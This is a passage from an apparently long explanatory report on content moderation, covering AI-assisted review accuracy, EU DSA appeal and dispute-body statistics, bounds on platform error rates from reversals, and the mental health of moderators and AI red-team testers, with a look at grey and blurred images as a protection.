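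Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* compared nine kinds of help for people checking facts. On the cases where the AI was least confident, showing people only its search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI's own verdict was right. It did not lower their accuracy when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 percent when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than they were without help when it was wrong. Warning them that the verdict might be mistaken did not prevent this drop.

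When people who were shown evidence handled only the uncertain cases, overall accuracy was 91.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone and 80.6 percent for a majority vote of unaided people. But as people practised, their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and the evidence stopped helping. Showing practised people the full output, with verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than they were without help, so help that suits new moderators could hinder experienced ones.

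Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had less success in a broader test. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* compared GPT-5-mini with people on nearly 1,600 questions, including some about spotting deception. Giving people the questions the AI was unsure about raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9 percent of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two likeliest answers raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, barely above the AI's 37.7. About two thirds of that improvement came on questions the AI had right, as people adopted its suggestions. On those it had wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be chance.

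Advice can also change whom moderators favour. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, had 50 people judge real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Unaided participants tended to side with the more powerful party in several kinds of dispute. Suggestions labelled as AI-generated reduced most of these biases but strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves from real moderators' judgments. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to good advice they believe comes from a machine, and a real model's advice could be worse.

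### Judging first, seeing the advice later

People may accept a suggestion without checking it for reasons other than laziness. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people choose to over-rely on suggestions, skipping the check when it would be more trouble for them than a mistake. If so, a moderator with a quota has good reason to accept a plausible verdict, and longer time limits or rewards for accuracy should help more than another warning.

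Another remedy is to hide the model's advice until the moderator has made a first decision. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites experiments in which this reduced over-reliance because people had to think about the case before seeing the advice, though the experiments did not test professional moderators. The method would also give a platform a record of moderators' initial decisions, which it otherwise lacks. If the record shows that moderators usually switch to the model's answer when they disagree with it, and are usually wrong when they switch, the advice is doing harm.

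In many queues, though, hiding the software's verdict would achieve little, because moderators who see only flagged posts already know the verdict. To conceal it, the platform would have to mix in posts that the software didn't flag, and pay for those reviews too. It could then check whether moderators judge the same kind of post more harshly when they see a flag.

A model can also be used to check verdicts after moderators have given them, so that they don't see its answer first. Thomas and colleagues simulated a system in which an LLM does this and another person reviews any verdict that differs from the LLM's. The LLM's verdict differed from the moderator's in 7.4 percent of 80,000 cases. The researchers reviewed 400 of these disagreements and judged the LLM correct in 49 percent of the hate speech cases, 43 percent of the harassment cases, 43 percent of the election misinformation cases,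 and 34 percent of the violent extremism cases. Weighted by the number of disagreements under each policy, these results suggest that about 3 percent of all the moderators' verdicts were mistakes that the LLM could catch. Finding them would take one extra review for every 13 or 14 verdicts.

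## What do appeals reveal about mistakes?

When a user wins an appeal, someone has reviewed a decision and judged it wrong. Platforms report large numbers of these reversals, but most users never appeal, and some who should win don't. Reversals can therefore show the minimum number of mistakes a platform made, but not the total.

### Where users can appeal

Users in the EU usually complain to the platform first. Under the DSA they have six months to do so, free of charge. They can also complain if the platform refused to remove something they reported. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, so the platform cannot leave it entirely to software.

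A second review helps most when the user can supply missing facts. But in October 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram gave users no way to explain an appeal or attach evidence. Meta denied breaking the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reported that Meta has since promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. The Commission made that promise binding on November 30, 2026, and gave Meta four months to carry it out. Ströbele Romero (2026) objects in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that unjustified account suspensions remain an unsolved problem.

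Users can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. Eleven such bodies existed by September 2026 (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*). All are currently free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. The platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to obey the ruling. Lawmakers made the rulings non-binding partly because experts feared that binding ones would hand the courts' work to private organisations.

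A court can order a platform to act, but few people would sue over one post. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues suggest that a well-reasoned ruling from a dispute body can help users decide whether a lawsuit is worth the money.

Meta's Oversight Board is a voluntary scheme that predates the DSA. Meta has agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts. Those rulings can expose a bad rule, but the board takes too few cases to show much about how often moderators make mistakes.

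### How often users win

In about two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or 30 percent, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms disclosed the outcomes of 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed the original decision in 39.1 percent of them. TikTok reversed 46.2 percent of 15.4 million, and YouTube 9.6 percent of 7.0 million. Google Search had another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes.

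Maynard calls this rate the "closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate", but it covers only appealed decisions. TikTok's higher rate could mean that it makes more mistakes than YouTube, that its users appeal only when they have a good case, or that it is more willing to reverse its decisions. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in those six months, so by its own judgment it receives many weak ones.

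TikTok's reinstatements can also be compared with all its removals. According to IT-Online, TikTok removed 184.0 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 and reinstated 8.8 million. That is 4.8 percent, the same share as in the previous quarter, when it reinstated 8.4 million of 175.3 million. TikTok (2026) included the earlier quarter's figure, as "fewer than 5%", in its data on the accuracy of its moderation. The figure is closer to a minimum than a maximum for the share of removals that were wrong, because TikTok can reinstate only the videos it looks at again.

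### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The classifier in the ten-million-post example removed 15,996 posts, of which 1,996, or 12.5 percent, were acceptable. Suppose that 20 percent of the users whose acceptable posts were removed appeal, and 80 percent of those appeals succeed. Suppose also that 5 percent of the users whose removed posts did break the rules appeal, and 5 percent of those appeals succeed.

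| | Removed | Appealed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable posts | 1,996 | 399 | 319 |
| Violating posts | 14,000 | 700 | 35 |
| Total | 15,996 | 1,099 | 354 |

About 32 percent of appeals succeed, and reversals amount to 2.2 percent of removals. Neither figure is close to the true error rate of 12.5 percent. The platform has corrected only 16 percent of its wrongful removals.

Both rates can change even if the number of mistakes stays the same. If an easier form led 40 percent of the wrongly treated users to appeal, 45 percent of appeals would succeed and reversals would rise to 4.2 percent of removals. The platform would look worse even though the change helped its users. If reviewers instead granted only 40 percent of the valid appeals, the two rates would fall to 18 percent and 1.2 percent.

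A failed appeal doesn't prove that the removal was right, either. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* describes one example. TikTok cited its rules on "violent and criminal behaviour" when it removed a video in which a fact-checker gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. The British fact-checking organisation appealed and lost, so any statistic based on reversals would count the removal as correct.

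### What an outside body found

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) has the most detailed figures from outside the platforms. The Centre is a certified dispute body in Dublin whose staff judge whether platforms followed their own rules. It received more than 24,000 disputes that year, of which about 12,400 were within its remit and contained enough information. It had decided about 10,300 by the end of March.

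In most of those decisions, the Centre did not examine the content. If a platform does not supply the content within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user by default, and it did so 7,378 times. It reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59 percent of them.

| Platform's decision | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Left up a post reported as hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
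| Left up a reported post, all policies | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed a post | almost 600 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | under 150 | 35% |

The hate speech figure covers 1,006 overturned decisions. The rate was highest for TikTok, at 83 percent, followed by Instagram at 74, Facebook at 61 and YouTube at 58.

These cases are far from a random sample of reported posts. Three campaign groups, which look for posts that moderation has missed, submitted more than 1,000 of the Centre's reviewed cases about posts left online. Their cases were mostly or entirely about hate speech. One group, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84 percent of its reviewed cases, most of them in Slovak. The Centre's findings are good evidence that platforms left many hateful posts online after someone had reported them, but they do not mean that platforms misjudge 70 percent of hate speech reports, because many reports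 concern harmless posts that nobody would take to a dispute body.

Default rulings also distort the totals. The Centre decided for the user in 88 percent of cases when these rulings are included, but in 59 percent of cases where it saw the content. Maynard reports that platforms lost 85.5 percent of the 7,770 out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025, and wonders whether only the strongest cases get that far or whether platforms judge their own decisions too generously. Default rulings caused by missing files may explain much of that rate. According to the European Commission, dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52 percent of cases closed in the first half of 2025.

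**Suspended accounts.** More than 5,000 of the eligible disputes were about suspensions, and the Centre could examine the content in fewer than 150 of them. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. The Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find it, or send the profile's short biography instead, which is of little use. Platforms therefore in effect choose which of these cases an outsider can examine. If they supply content more readily when they expect to win, the Centre's 35 percent is too low.

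YouTube said in 2025 that it had withheld material because the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The two later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first files.

### Do platforms obey the rulings?

The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three campaign groups' cases and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. In the rest, the platforms rejected the ruling or did not respond. Some individual users had more success. Facebook restored a Czech photographer's nude picture about three months after the photographer complained. The nipples in the picture were already blurred, as Meta's rules require.

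Another dispute body, User Rights in Berlin, asks platforms what they did after each ruling. Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched the ruling almost 90 percent of the time at TikTok and about 13 percent at Meta. That measure includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69 percent of cases at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and under 7 percent at Meta. Two of the article's authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth. But *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published by the European Commission in November 2026, also lists the implementation of rulings among five problem areas.

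Sullivan and colleagues, who work with platforms through an industry group, are more worried about the fees. They describe a laboratory experiment in which the possibility of an outside appeal made a simulated platform's decisions more accurate. In that experiment, complainants paid a fee that was refunded only if they won, and the platform had to obey the ruling. The real system has neither feature, though Hungary's dispute body did charge about 10 euros until March 2026, when the regulator cut the fee to zero. A fee would probably deter some weak complaints, and some good ones from people who can't afford it. It would also change the success rate without changing any moderation decisions, which is another reason not to treat that rate as a measure of accuracy.

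### What reversals can prove

Reversals can still test a platform's claims about itself. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) reason that there must be at least as many wrongful removals as genuine reversals, because every genuine reversal corrects a wrongful removal. The researchers work at Meta, and their paper is purely theoretical and uses no platform data.

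Let D be the number of removals in a batch, R the number the platform later reversed, and ε the share of those reversals that were not real admissions of error. Then

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) · R

Suppose the platform declared in advance that at most a share b of its removals would be wrong. It has missed that target if

(1 − ε) · R / D > b

In the paper's example, a platform with a target of 97 percent precision makes a million removals and reverses 47,000. Its own records put the error rate at 4.7 percent or more, above the 3 percent it allowed itself. The platform could object that some reversals were only gestures of goodwill. To rescue the target, though, that would have to be true of at least

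1 − 30,000 / 47,000 = 36.2 percent

of them. Nor does the platform have to wait for the last appeal. If all the reversals are genuine, the target is out of reach once the count passes 30,000.

The 47,000 mistakes found through appeals are a minimum, because any mistakes that nobody appeals can only add to that number. The differences between people who appeal and people who don't would bias an estimate of the total number of mistakes, but they don't affect this minimum.

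The same reasoning explains why the test cannot confirm that a target has been met. In the ten-million-post example, 354 of the classifier's removals were reversed, or 2.2 percent. The classifier would pass a test against a 3 percent limit even though 12.5 percent of its removals were wrong. It would fail against a 1 percent limit unless more than about 55 percent of the reversals were not genuine, compared with 10 percent in the example. A platform can also avoid failing by rejecting more appeals, without correcting any mistakes.

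### When the test is valid

The test assumes that each reversal in the platform's records belongs to the batch of removals in question and is counted only once. Dividing March's reversals by March's removals breaks this assumption, because some of the reversals concern posts removed in February. Agarwal and colleagues think that when a platform seems to fail the test, the most likely reason is mismatched records. For instance, its list of restored posts might mix successful appeals with posts restored in bulk after a software fault.

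The second reviewer must also have the same evidence as the first, apply the same version of the policy and be equally strict. If a removal looked right until the user explained the joke, the first reviewer did not make a mistake in this sense. Meta's new text box should therefore make appeals fairer, but it will probably also make the test harder to use unless Meta records which reversals depended on new information.

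A reversed removal must really have broken the platform's own policy, although ε allows for some that did not. If the software and the reviewers misread the policy in the same way, as both moderators may have done in the Taliban case, the appeal fails and the mistake is not counted. Finally, the platform must have set its target beforehand for that particular batch. A long-run average or an aspiration would not be enough, because one bad month would not contradict it.

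Agarwal and colleagues prove that comparing reversals with the results of an audit, instead of a target, tests the measurements rather than the quality of moderation. Suppose auditors sample removals and conclude that at most 4 percent were wrong, but the platform has reversed 4.7 percent. There must be an error in the audit or the records. But if moderation gets worse and the auditors correctly raise their upper limit to 13 percent, the comparison no longer signals a problem.

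User reports set a similar limit on recall. If a platform correctly removes T posts, and later removes C more that it had missed until users reported them, its recall cannot exceed T / (T + C), as long as T includes every correct removal by any of its systems. TikTok appears, from its figures, to have calculated its published recall in much this way. If so, the published figure is only the maximum possible recall.

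### What outsiders would need

EU reports contain some of the figures needed for these tests, including precision and recall. But platforms do not have to declare in advance a target that they could then miss. The law also leaves "accuracy" undefined, so a platform may define it as the share of decisions that users did not get overturned. Reversals then cannot serve as an independent check on accuracy, because the accuracy figure is calculated from them.

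TikTok's reversal rate is hard to compare from outside the company with its statement that 97.6 percent of automated decisions were correct. The rate for the second half of 2025 implies about 7.1 million reversals in the EU. That is 6.4 percent of TikTok's 112 million removals, which seems to conflict with the statement, but only 2.8 percent of the 258.7 million actions of all kinds listed in its report. Removals alone may be the wrong base, because complaints can also concern other penalties or posts that TikTok declined to remove. The 97.6 percent covers only automated decisions, and nobody outside TikTok can tell how many of the reversals involved those.

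Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish a target for each defined group of decisions, such as one policy in one language, along with the number of removals, how many were open to appeal and how many the platform reversed. The number open to appeal matters because if users can contest only 2 percent of removals, reversals can never exceed a 3 percent limit, and staying under that limit should count as uninformative rather than as a pass.

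A combined reversal rate can also hide differences between groups. Meta's combined rate of 4.1 percent for Facebook and Instagram would be consistent with a target of 90 percent precision, but the rate for Facebook posts in Italian was 23.1 percent. If Meta had promised 90 percent precision for those posts, it could have kept the promise only if at least 57 percent of the reversals were not admissions of error.

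A platform might declare a target so low that it could never miss it. To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues suggest making platforms publish the target they use internally and give a reason whenever they change it. A regulator would still need access to internal documents to check that the published target matched the internal one.

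## What does the work do to reviewers' mental health?

Moderators who often see abuse and violence describe symptoms of trauma, and in the main surveys between a third and a half have scores that suggest depression. It is harder to tell how much of this the work causes, because none of these surveys tested people before they started the job. Researchers know even less about chatbot raters and the people who deliberately provoke a model into giving harmful answers.

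### What moderators describe

For *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, Spence and Bifulco (2023) interviewed eleven moderators in eight countries whose work included images of child sexual abuse. Some said that the job did not affect them, but each of them described some past or present difficulty when questioned further.

The moderators involuntarily recalled the images, often when they were near children or having sex with a partner. A couple of them avoided children, and others became much more protective of them. One was afraid to fall asleep and slept only two or three hours a night for a week.

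Many moderators coped by shutting down their feelings, which took a few months to learn. One said that colleagues seemed to "transform into robots". The numbness made the work bearable, but a couple of moderators wondered whether something was wrong with them if they could watch such things. The job also made moderators more cynical, and a couple of the women grew suspicious of men in general. Spence and Bifulco think this change in outlook is potentially more insidious than the intrusive images, because it develops slowly and may outlast the job.

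Less graphic material may have similar effects. The researchers quote a moderator from an earlier study who worked with hate speech and began scanning every tattooed white man in the street for hate symbols.

The symptoms can become disabling. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history who came to their Barcelona clinic after five years as a moderator. For a year she had suffered daily panic attacks, nightmares and intrusive images of what she had seen at work. She avoided her son and was terrified for his safety. Therapy and an antidepressant relieved only some of her symptoms.

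### Trauma at second hand

Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2025) traces the idea to studies of people who work with trauma survivors, such as social workers. The symptoms closely resemble those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD): intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness. An overlapping term, vicarious trauma, emphasises a lasting change in how someone sees the world. Burnout combines exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of achieving little, and people can develop it without seeing anything traumatic.

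A moderator can be diagnosed with PTSD because of material they view at work. Since 2013, the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, has recognised repeated or extreme exposure to the details of traumatic events as a possible cause. Exposure through a screen counts only if it is part of someone's work, so watching violent clips outside work would not qualify.

Most studies of moderators use questionnaires, which cannot diagnose anyone. Researchers add up a person's answers and compare the total with a cutoff. In a diagnostic interview, a clinician asks what happened and judges whether the symptoms relate to it and meet the full definition of the disorder. Gonzalez and Matias stress that a high score is a reason to see a professional, and that a low score does not rule out a problem.

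When a disorder is fairly rare, a screening questionnaire can flag many more people than have it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 moderators have PTSD, and that a questionnaire flags 80 percent of them and 20 percent of everyone else. It flags 40 people with PTSD and 190 without it. Researchers would report "probable PTSD" in 23 percent of moderators, although only 5 percent have it.

Some questionnaires are also poorly suited to moderators. The standard scale for secondary traumatic stress assumes that workers can choose their cases, but many moderators cannot. Gonzalez and Matias found studies validating the scale in only three languages and five countries, and they report serious gaps in validation in the regions where much of this work takes place.

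### What the surveys found

Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, surveyed moderators recruited through social media and professional networks. Respondents averaged 34 years old and more than four years in the job. They completed the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of distress over the past week, scored from 0 to 40. More than a third scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and almost half scored 13 or higher, a level associated with clinical depression.

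An open survey may attract people whom the job has hurt, and the researchers could not check that everyone who replied was a moderator. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, therefore repeated the work at one company that moderates for the entertainment industry. About 80 percent of its moderators took part. Most of these 160 people were men in Asia who had done the job for less than two years. Fewer of them were distressed than in the open survey, but 24 percent still scored in the moderate-to-severe range and 34 percent scored 13 or higher. Of the 89 who had moved from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved.

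Around two thirds of these moderators had used the company's wellbeing service. They had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than those who had not, but not significantly less general distress or better wellbeing. Most of the 160 said that the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40 percent thought it improved their mental health. Middlesex University went further in a press release, *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025), saying that the service "made a real difference in improving their mental health". A survey taken at one time cannot establish that, because people with less trauma may have been readier to use the service. It is also possible that the most distressed went to it first, which would hide some of its benefit.

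In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) used separate questionnaires for PTSD and depression. They surveyed 166 moderators recruited among contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see distressing material. Trained interviewers assessed everyone in the Seattle groups twice, three months apart. Microsoft paid for the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

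| Group | People | Probable depression | Probable PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open survey, 2024 | 188 | 48% | not tested |
| One company, 2025 | 160 | 34% | not tested |
| International moderators | 166 | 48% | 26% |
| Seattle moderators | 19 | 42% | 26% |
| Seattle comparison group | 26 | 31% | 15% |

Five of the 19 Seattle moderators scored above the questionnaire's cutoff for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. The questionnaire may have flagged too many people, as in the example above. It also covered trauma from any part of a person's life, while the interviewers seem to have concentrated on trauma at work. With only 19 people, one case is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 26 percent, so the interviews do not refute the questionnaire's figure.

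Interviewers found a current mood disorder, such as depression, in three of the Seattle moderators and in nobody in the comparison group. The paper's statement that moderators were eight times as likely to have one is based on those three people, and three months later the groups no longer differed significantly. Eleven of the 19 moderators had had major depression in the past, compared with seven of the 26 people in the comparison group, but the study does not establish whether the moderators' depression began before or after they took the job. Hazardous drinking was reported by 38 percent of the comparison group and 11 percent of the moderators.

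All these rates look high beside figures for the general population, but how high depends heavily on which figure is used. Gauthier and colleagues cite yearly rates of depression between 2 and 10 percent across countries. Those rates come from diagnostic interviews, which are bound to give lower numbers than questionnaire cutoffs do. The comparison group's 31 percent is a fairer baseline, although technical support can be stressful too. The CORE-10 raises a similar problem. Spence and DeMarco cite a general population average of 4.7, while a later study of African moderators cites 9.9. The average of 10.7 among Spence and DeMarco's moderators is more than double the first figure but only slightly above the second.

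### The Kenyan diagnoses and the African survey

In December 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators in Kenya filed medical reports with an employment court in Nairobi. Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist who heads mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with PTSD and other conditions, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024). The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* lists severe PTSD, generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder among the diagnoses.

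The reports are evidence in a lawsuit by 185 former moderators against Meta and its contractor in Kenya, Samasource. The moderators want compensation for psychological harm and unfair treatment. They also say they lost their jobs despite a court order, according to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. Meta's lawyers have argued that the court has no jurisdiction over a foreign company and that Meta did not employ the moderators, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports.

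A psychiatrist's diagnosis is much better evidence about one person than a questionnaire score. But these diagnoses cannot show how common PTSD is among moderators, because everyone Kanyanya examined was suing over their health, and people who felt well had less reason to join. News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* puts the number he examined at 140, so nearly all of them must have received a diagnosis. The total is a minimum number of cases, not a rate, though more than 140 people from one contractor is a lot.

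In *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed moderators across Africa, not only those in the lawsuit. Most of the 134 respondents had worked for contractors of Meta or TikTok. Respondents averaged 21.9 on the CORE-10, twice the average at the company Spence and DeMarco studied, and 55 percent scored above the researchers' threshold for moderate-to-severe distress.

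Differences in exposure and recruitment could explain the gap. About two thirds of the African moderators saw distressing material several times a day, while 29 percent of those at the company saw it daily. The researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, many of them connected to unions, which may have attracted people with complaints.

Working conditions probably contributed as well. In interviews with 15 of the respondents, some who had moved abroad for the job described living with expired work permits, which made them afraid of the police and unable to visit their families. They also said that counsellors reported their conversations to managers. Confidentiality agreements and stigma discouraged them from talking to anyone else.

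Former moderators were more distressed than current ones. Among those who had worked on TikTok, former moderators averaged 21.1 on the CORE-10 and current ones averaged 17.2. Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret this as lasting harm, and Kanyanya found that many of the people he examined still had signs of PTSD and depression a year after leaving. But the most distressed moderators may also have been the most likely to leave. Unemployment could have worsened their distress afterwards, as former moderators with another job scored about four points lower than those without one.

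### Does more exposure do more harm?

Both of Spence's surveys found the most distress among moderators who saw distressing material every day. In the single-company survey, those who saw it daily scored 4.7 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it less than monthly. Of the moderators exposed daily, 35 percent (16 of 46) scored in the healthy or low range, compared with 66 percent of the others.

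Gauthier and colleagues found little link between hours of exposure and PTSD symptoms. Among the 90 moderators in their international sample who reported a trauma, each extra daily hour of distressing material was associated with a score 0.64 points higher on an 80-point PTSD scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Symptoms were much more strongly linked to negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser", recent stress, and avoidant coping, which includes drinking and giving up on a problem. Moderators who thought poorly of their workplace's culture also tended to be more depressed.

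The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different amounts of exposure. Spence and DeMarco compared people who saw distressing material daily with people who rarely saw it. In Gauthier's samples, moderators typically spent two or three hours a day on it, so nearly all of them would have been in Spence's most exposed group. At the company Spence studied, moderators exposed weekly or monthly were hardly more distressed than those exposed less often, and distress jumped only with daily exposure. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an hour more or less a day may make little difference to people who already see such material daily.

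Gauthier and colleagues did not rule out a sizeable effect either. Their margin of error allows for an effect of up to 1.9 points for each extra hour, or almost eight points over four hours. They suspect that employers' limits kept the range of exposure too narrow to detect a link, and warn that a stronger one could emerge with longer hours.

Their calculation could also hide part of the effect. It held constant how many intrusive memories people had and how much these upset them, but exposure may harm people by causing these memories. Suppose an extra hour of exposure a day causes two more intrusive memories, and each adds half a point to the PTSD score. The extra hour then adds one point. But the calculation would show no difference between people who had different exposure but the same number of memories, so exposure would seem harmless.

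Negative thoughts predicted depression three months later in the Seattle groups, but such thoughts are partly a symptom of depression, and the researchers did not adjust for how depressed people were at the start. Someone who is depressed in March and thinks "I'm a loser" is quite likely to be depressed in June, whatever caused the depression.

Spence and colleagues' first survey supports the view that workplaces matter. The link between exposure and distress was no longer significant once they took account of whether moderators had supportive colleagues, received feedback on the value of their work and felt guilty about taking breaks. They concluded that support protects people from the material, but they did not test whether exposure does less harm to moderators with supportive colleagues. The result could also arise because employers who offer little support give people more distressing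 work, or because distressed people withdraw from colleagues and feel guiltier about breaks.

Differences in who took part do not seem to explain the link between exposure and distress. The link appeared in the open survey, at a company where four in five moderators replied, and among moderators in Africa. The moderators in Africa reported their exposure on a seven-step scale, and distress rose by 0.9 points per step. The difference between the least and most frequent exposure was therefore 5.4 points, close to the 4.7 at Spence's company.

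A more serious concern is that researchers measured exposure by asking moderators how often they saw something distressing, and a moderator who is already struggling may count more posts as distressing. Employers could check these answers against their records of which posts each person reviewed.

Staff turnover could also distort the results. Suppose 40 of 100 moderators with heavy exposure become severely distressed, compared with 20 of 100 with light exposure. If half of the distressed people in the first group and a fifth in the second quit, a survey of those who remain finds severe distress in 25 percent and 17 percent, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to eight. Gauthier's study and the survey at Spence's company both covered current staff, so turnover cannot explain why they disagree, but it may have led both to underestimate the harm.

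On balance, daily exposure probably does more harm than occasional exposure, and stress and poor working conditions probably add to the harm. To separate these causes, researchers would have to follow recruits from before their first shift until after they leave. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked people for 18 months, longer than most studies, but they were using a programme meant to protect their mental health.

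### Raters and people who test models

Some work on chatbots involves the same material as moderation, though a rater who compares two recipes sees none of it. Abdelkadir and colleagues note that workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence to help make ChatGPT safer. Rachael Sawyer's job rating Gemini's answers also came to involve such material.

None of the surveys above reports results for chatbot raters. The most similar group is Gauthier's 26 data labellers and technical support workers. Almost a third scored above the cutoff for depression, but the interviewers recorded a traumatic experience at work for only one of them. That would fit a job that is stressful without being traumatic, but the group is small and mixes two occupations.

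Companies also pay people to provoke a model into giving harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming, so that developers can fix the weakness before the public finds it. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teaming carries risks that moderation does not. The tester imagines someone who wants to do harm, keeps writing to the model as that person would until it complies, then records the answer and starts again. To find out whether a model will produce racist propaganda, for example, a tester may have to adopt the coded language of white supremacists.

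Unlike a moderator, a tester has helped to make the material being judged. Pendse and colleagues therefore expect moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest beliefs. In the interviews and press accounts they cite, testers describe persistent guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. These accounts show that some testers suffer but don't measure how many do.

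The rest of the argument relies on comparisons with other activities. American veterans who had killed someone had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers controlled for how much violence they had seen. But testers know they aren't hurting anyone.

In a virtual reality experiment, participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she was not real, and weaker signs when she communicated only by text. The experiment suggests that acting out harm can be upsetting even when the victim is imaginary, but stress during a session is very different from a lasting disorder.

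Anthropic's testers, however, reported feeling positive about the work when the company gave them questionnaires about their wellbeing. They may have had easier tasks than the testers in the interviews, or the people who agreed to take part may have been better suited to the work. Gauthier and colleagues think the risks they found among moderators could also arise in red-teaming, but they did not study testers. A fair test would compare people who write harmful requests with colleagues who only read the answers, since both would see the same material.

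## What protects reviewers, and what do employers owe them?

Employers try to protect reviewers by softening disturbing material, training them to cope with it, or limiting how much they see. Recent experiments found no benefit from softening the material, and there is no good evidence yet that the training works. Limiting exposure probably helps more, but it costs money, and outsourcing makes it unclear which company should pay.

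### Grey and blurred images

Meta lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey. Colour and fine detail, such as blood or a frightened face, arouse emotion, so removing them should make an image less upsetting. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (2026) with online workers, few of whom had moderated before. The participants judged 32 images, 24 of them disturbing, against a version of Facebook's rules. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily.

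In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 309 people to see ordinary, grey or blurred images. Mood and anxiety worsened about equally in all three groups. People who saw blurred images had 42 percent more intrusive memories than those who saw ordinary ones, but the margin of error ran from 6 percent fewer to more than twice as many, so the difference could be due to chance. The margin for grey images ran from 25 percent fewer to 69 percent more, so they could still have a modest benefit.

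In the second experiment, 365 people chose their image format, as Meta's moderators can. Seventy percent chose ordinary images, about half of them because they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose grey or blurred images had as many intrusive memories as the others and found the memories more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people chose those formats. Yet two thirds of those who chose grey said it had made the images less powerful. An employer that only asks moderators whether they like a tool could easily overestimate how well it works.

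Participants who saw blurred images said they tried hard to imagine the missing details, which might explain why blurring didn't help. The researchers did not test that explanation directly.

Grey and blurred images did not seem to reduce accuracy. In the first experiment, participants in every group recognised about 13.5 of 14 clear violations. But the researchers chose images that people could still identify when blurred, and they excluded anyone who missed more than three of the 14. Real moderators also have to decide borderline cases in seconds, and the decision may depend on a small wound or a half-hidden weapon.

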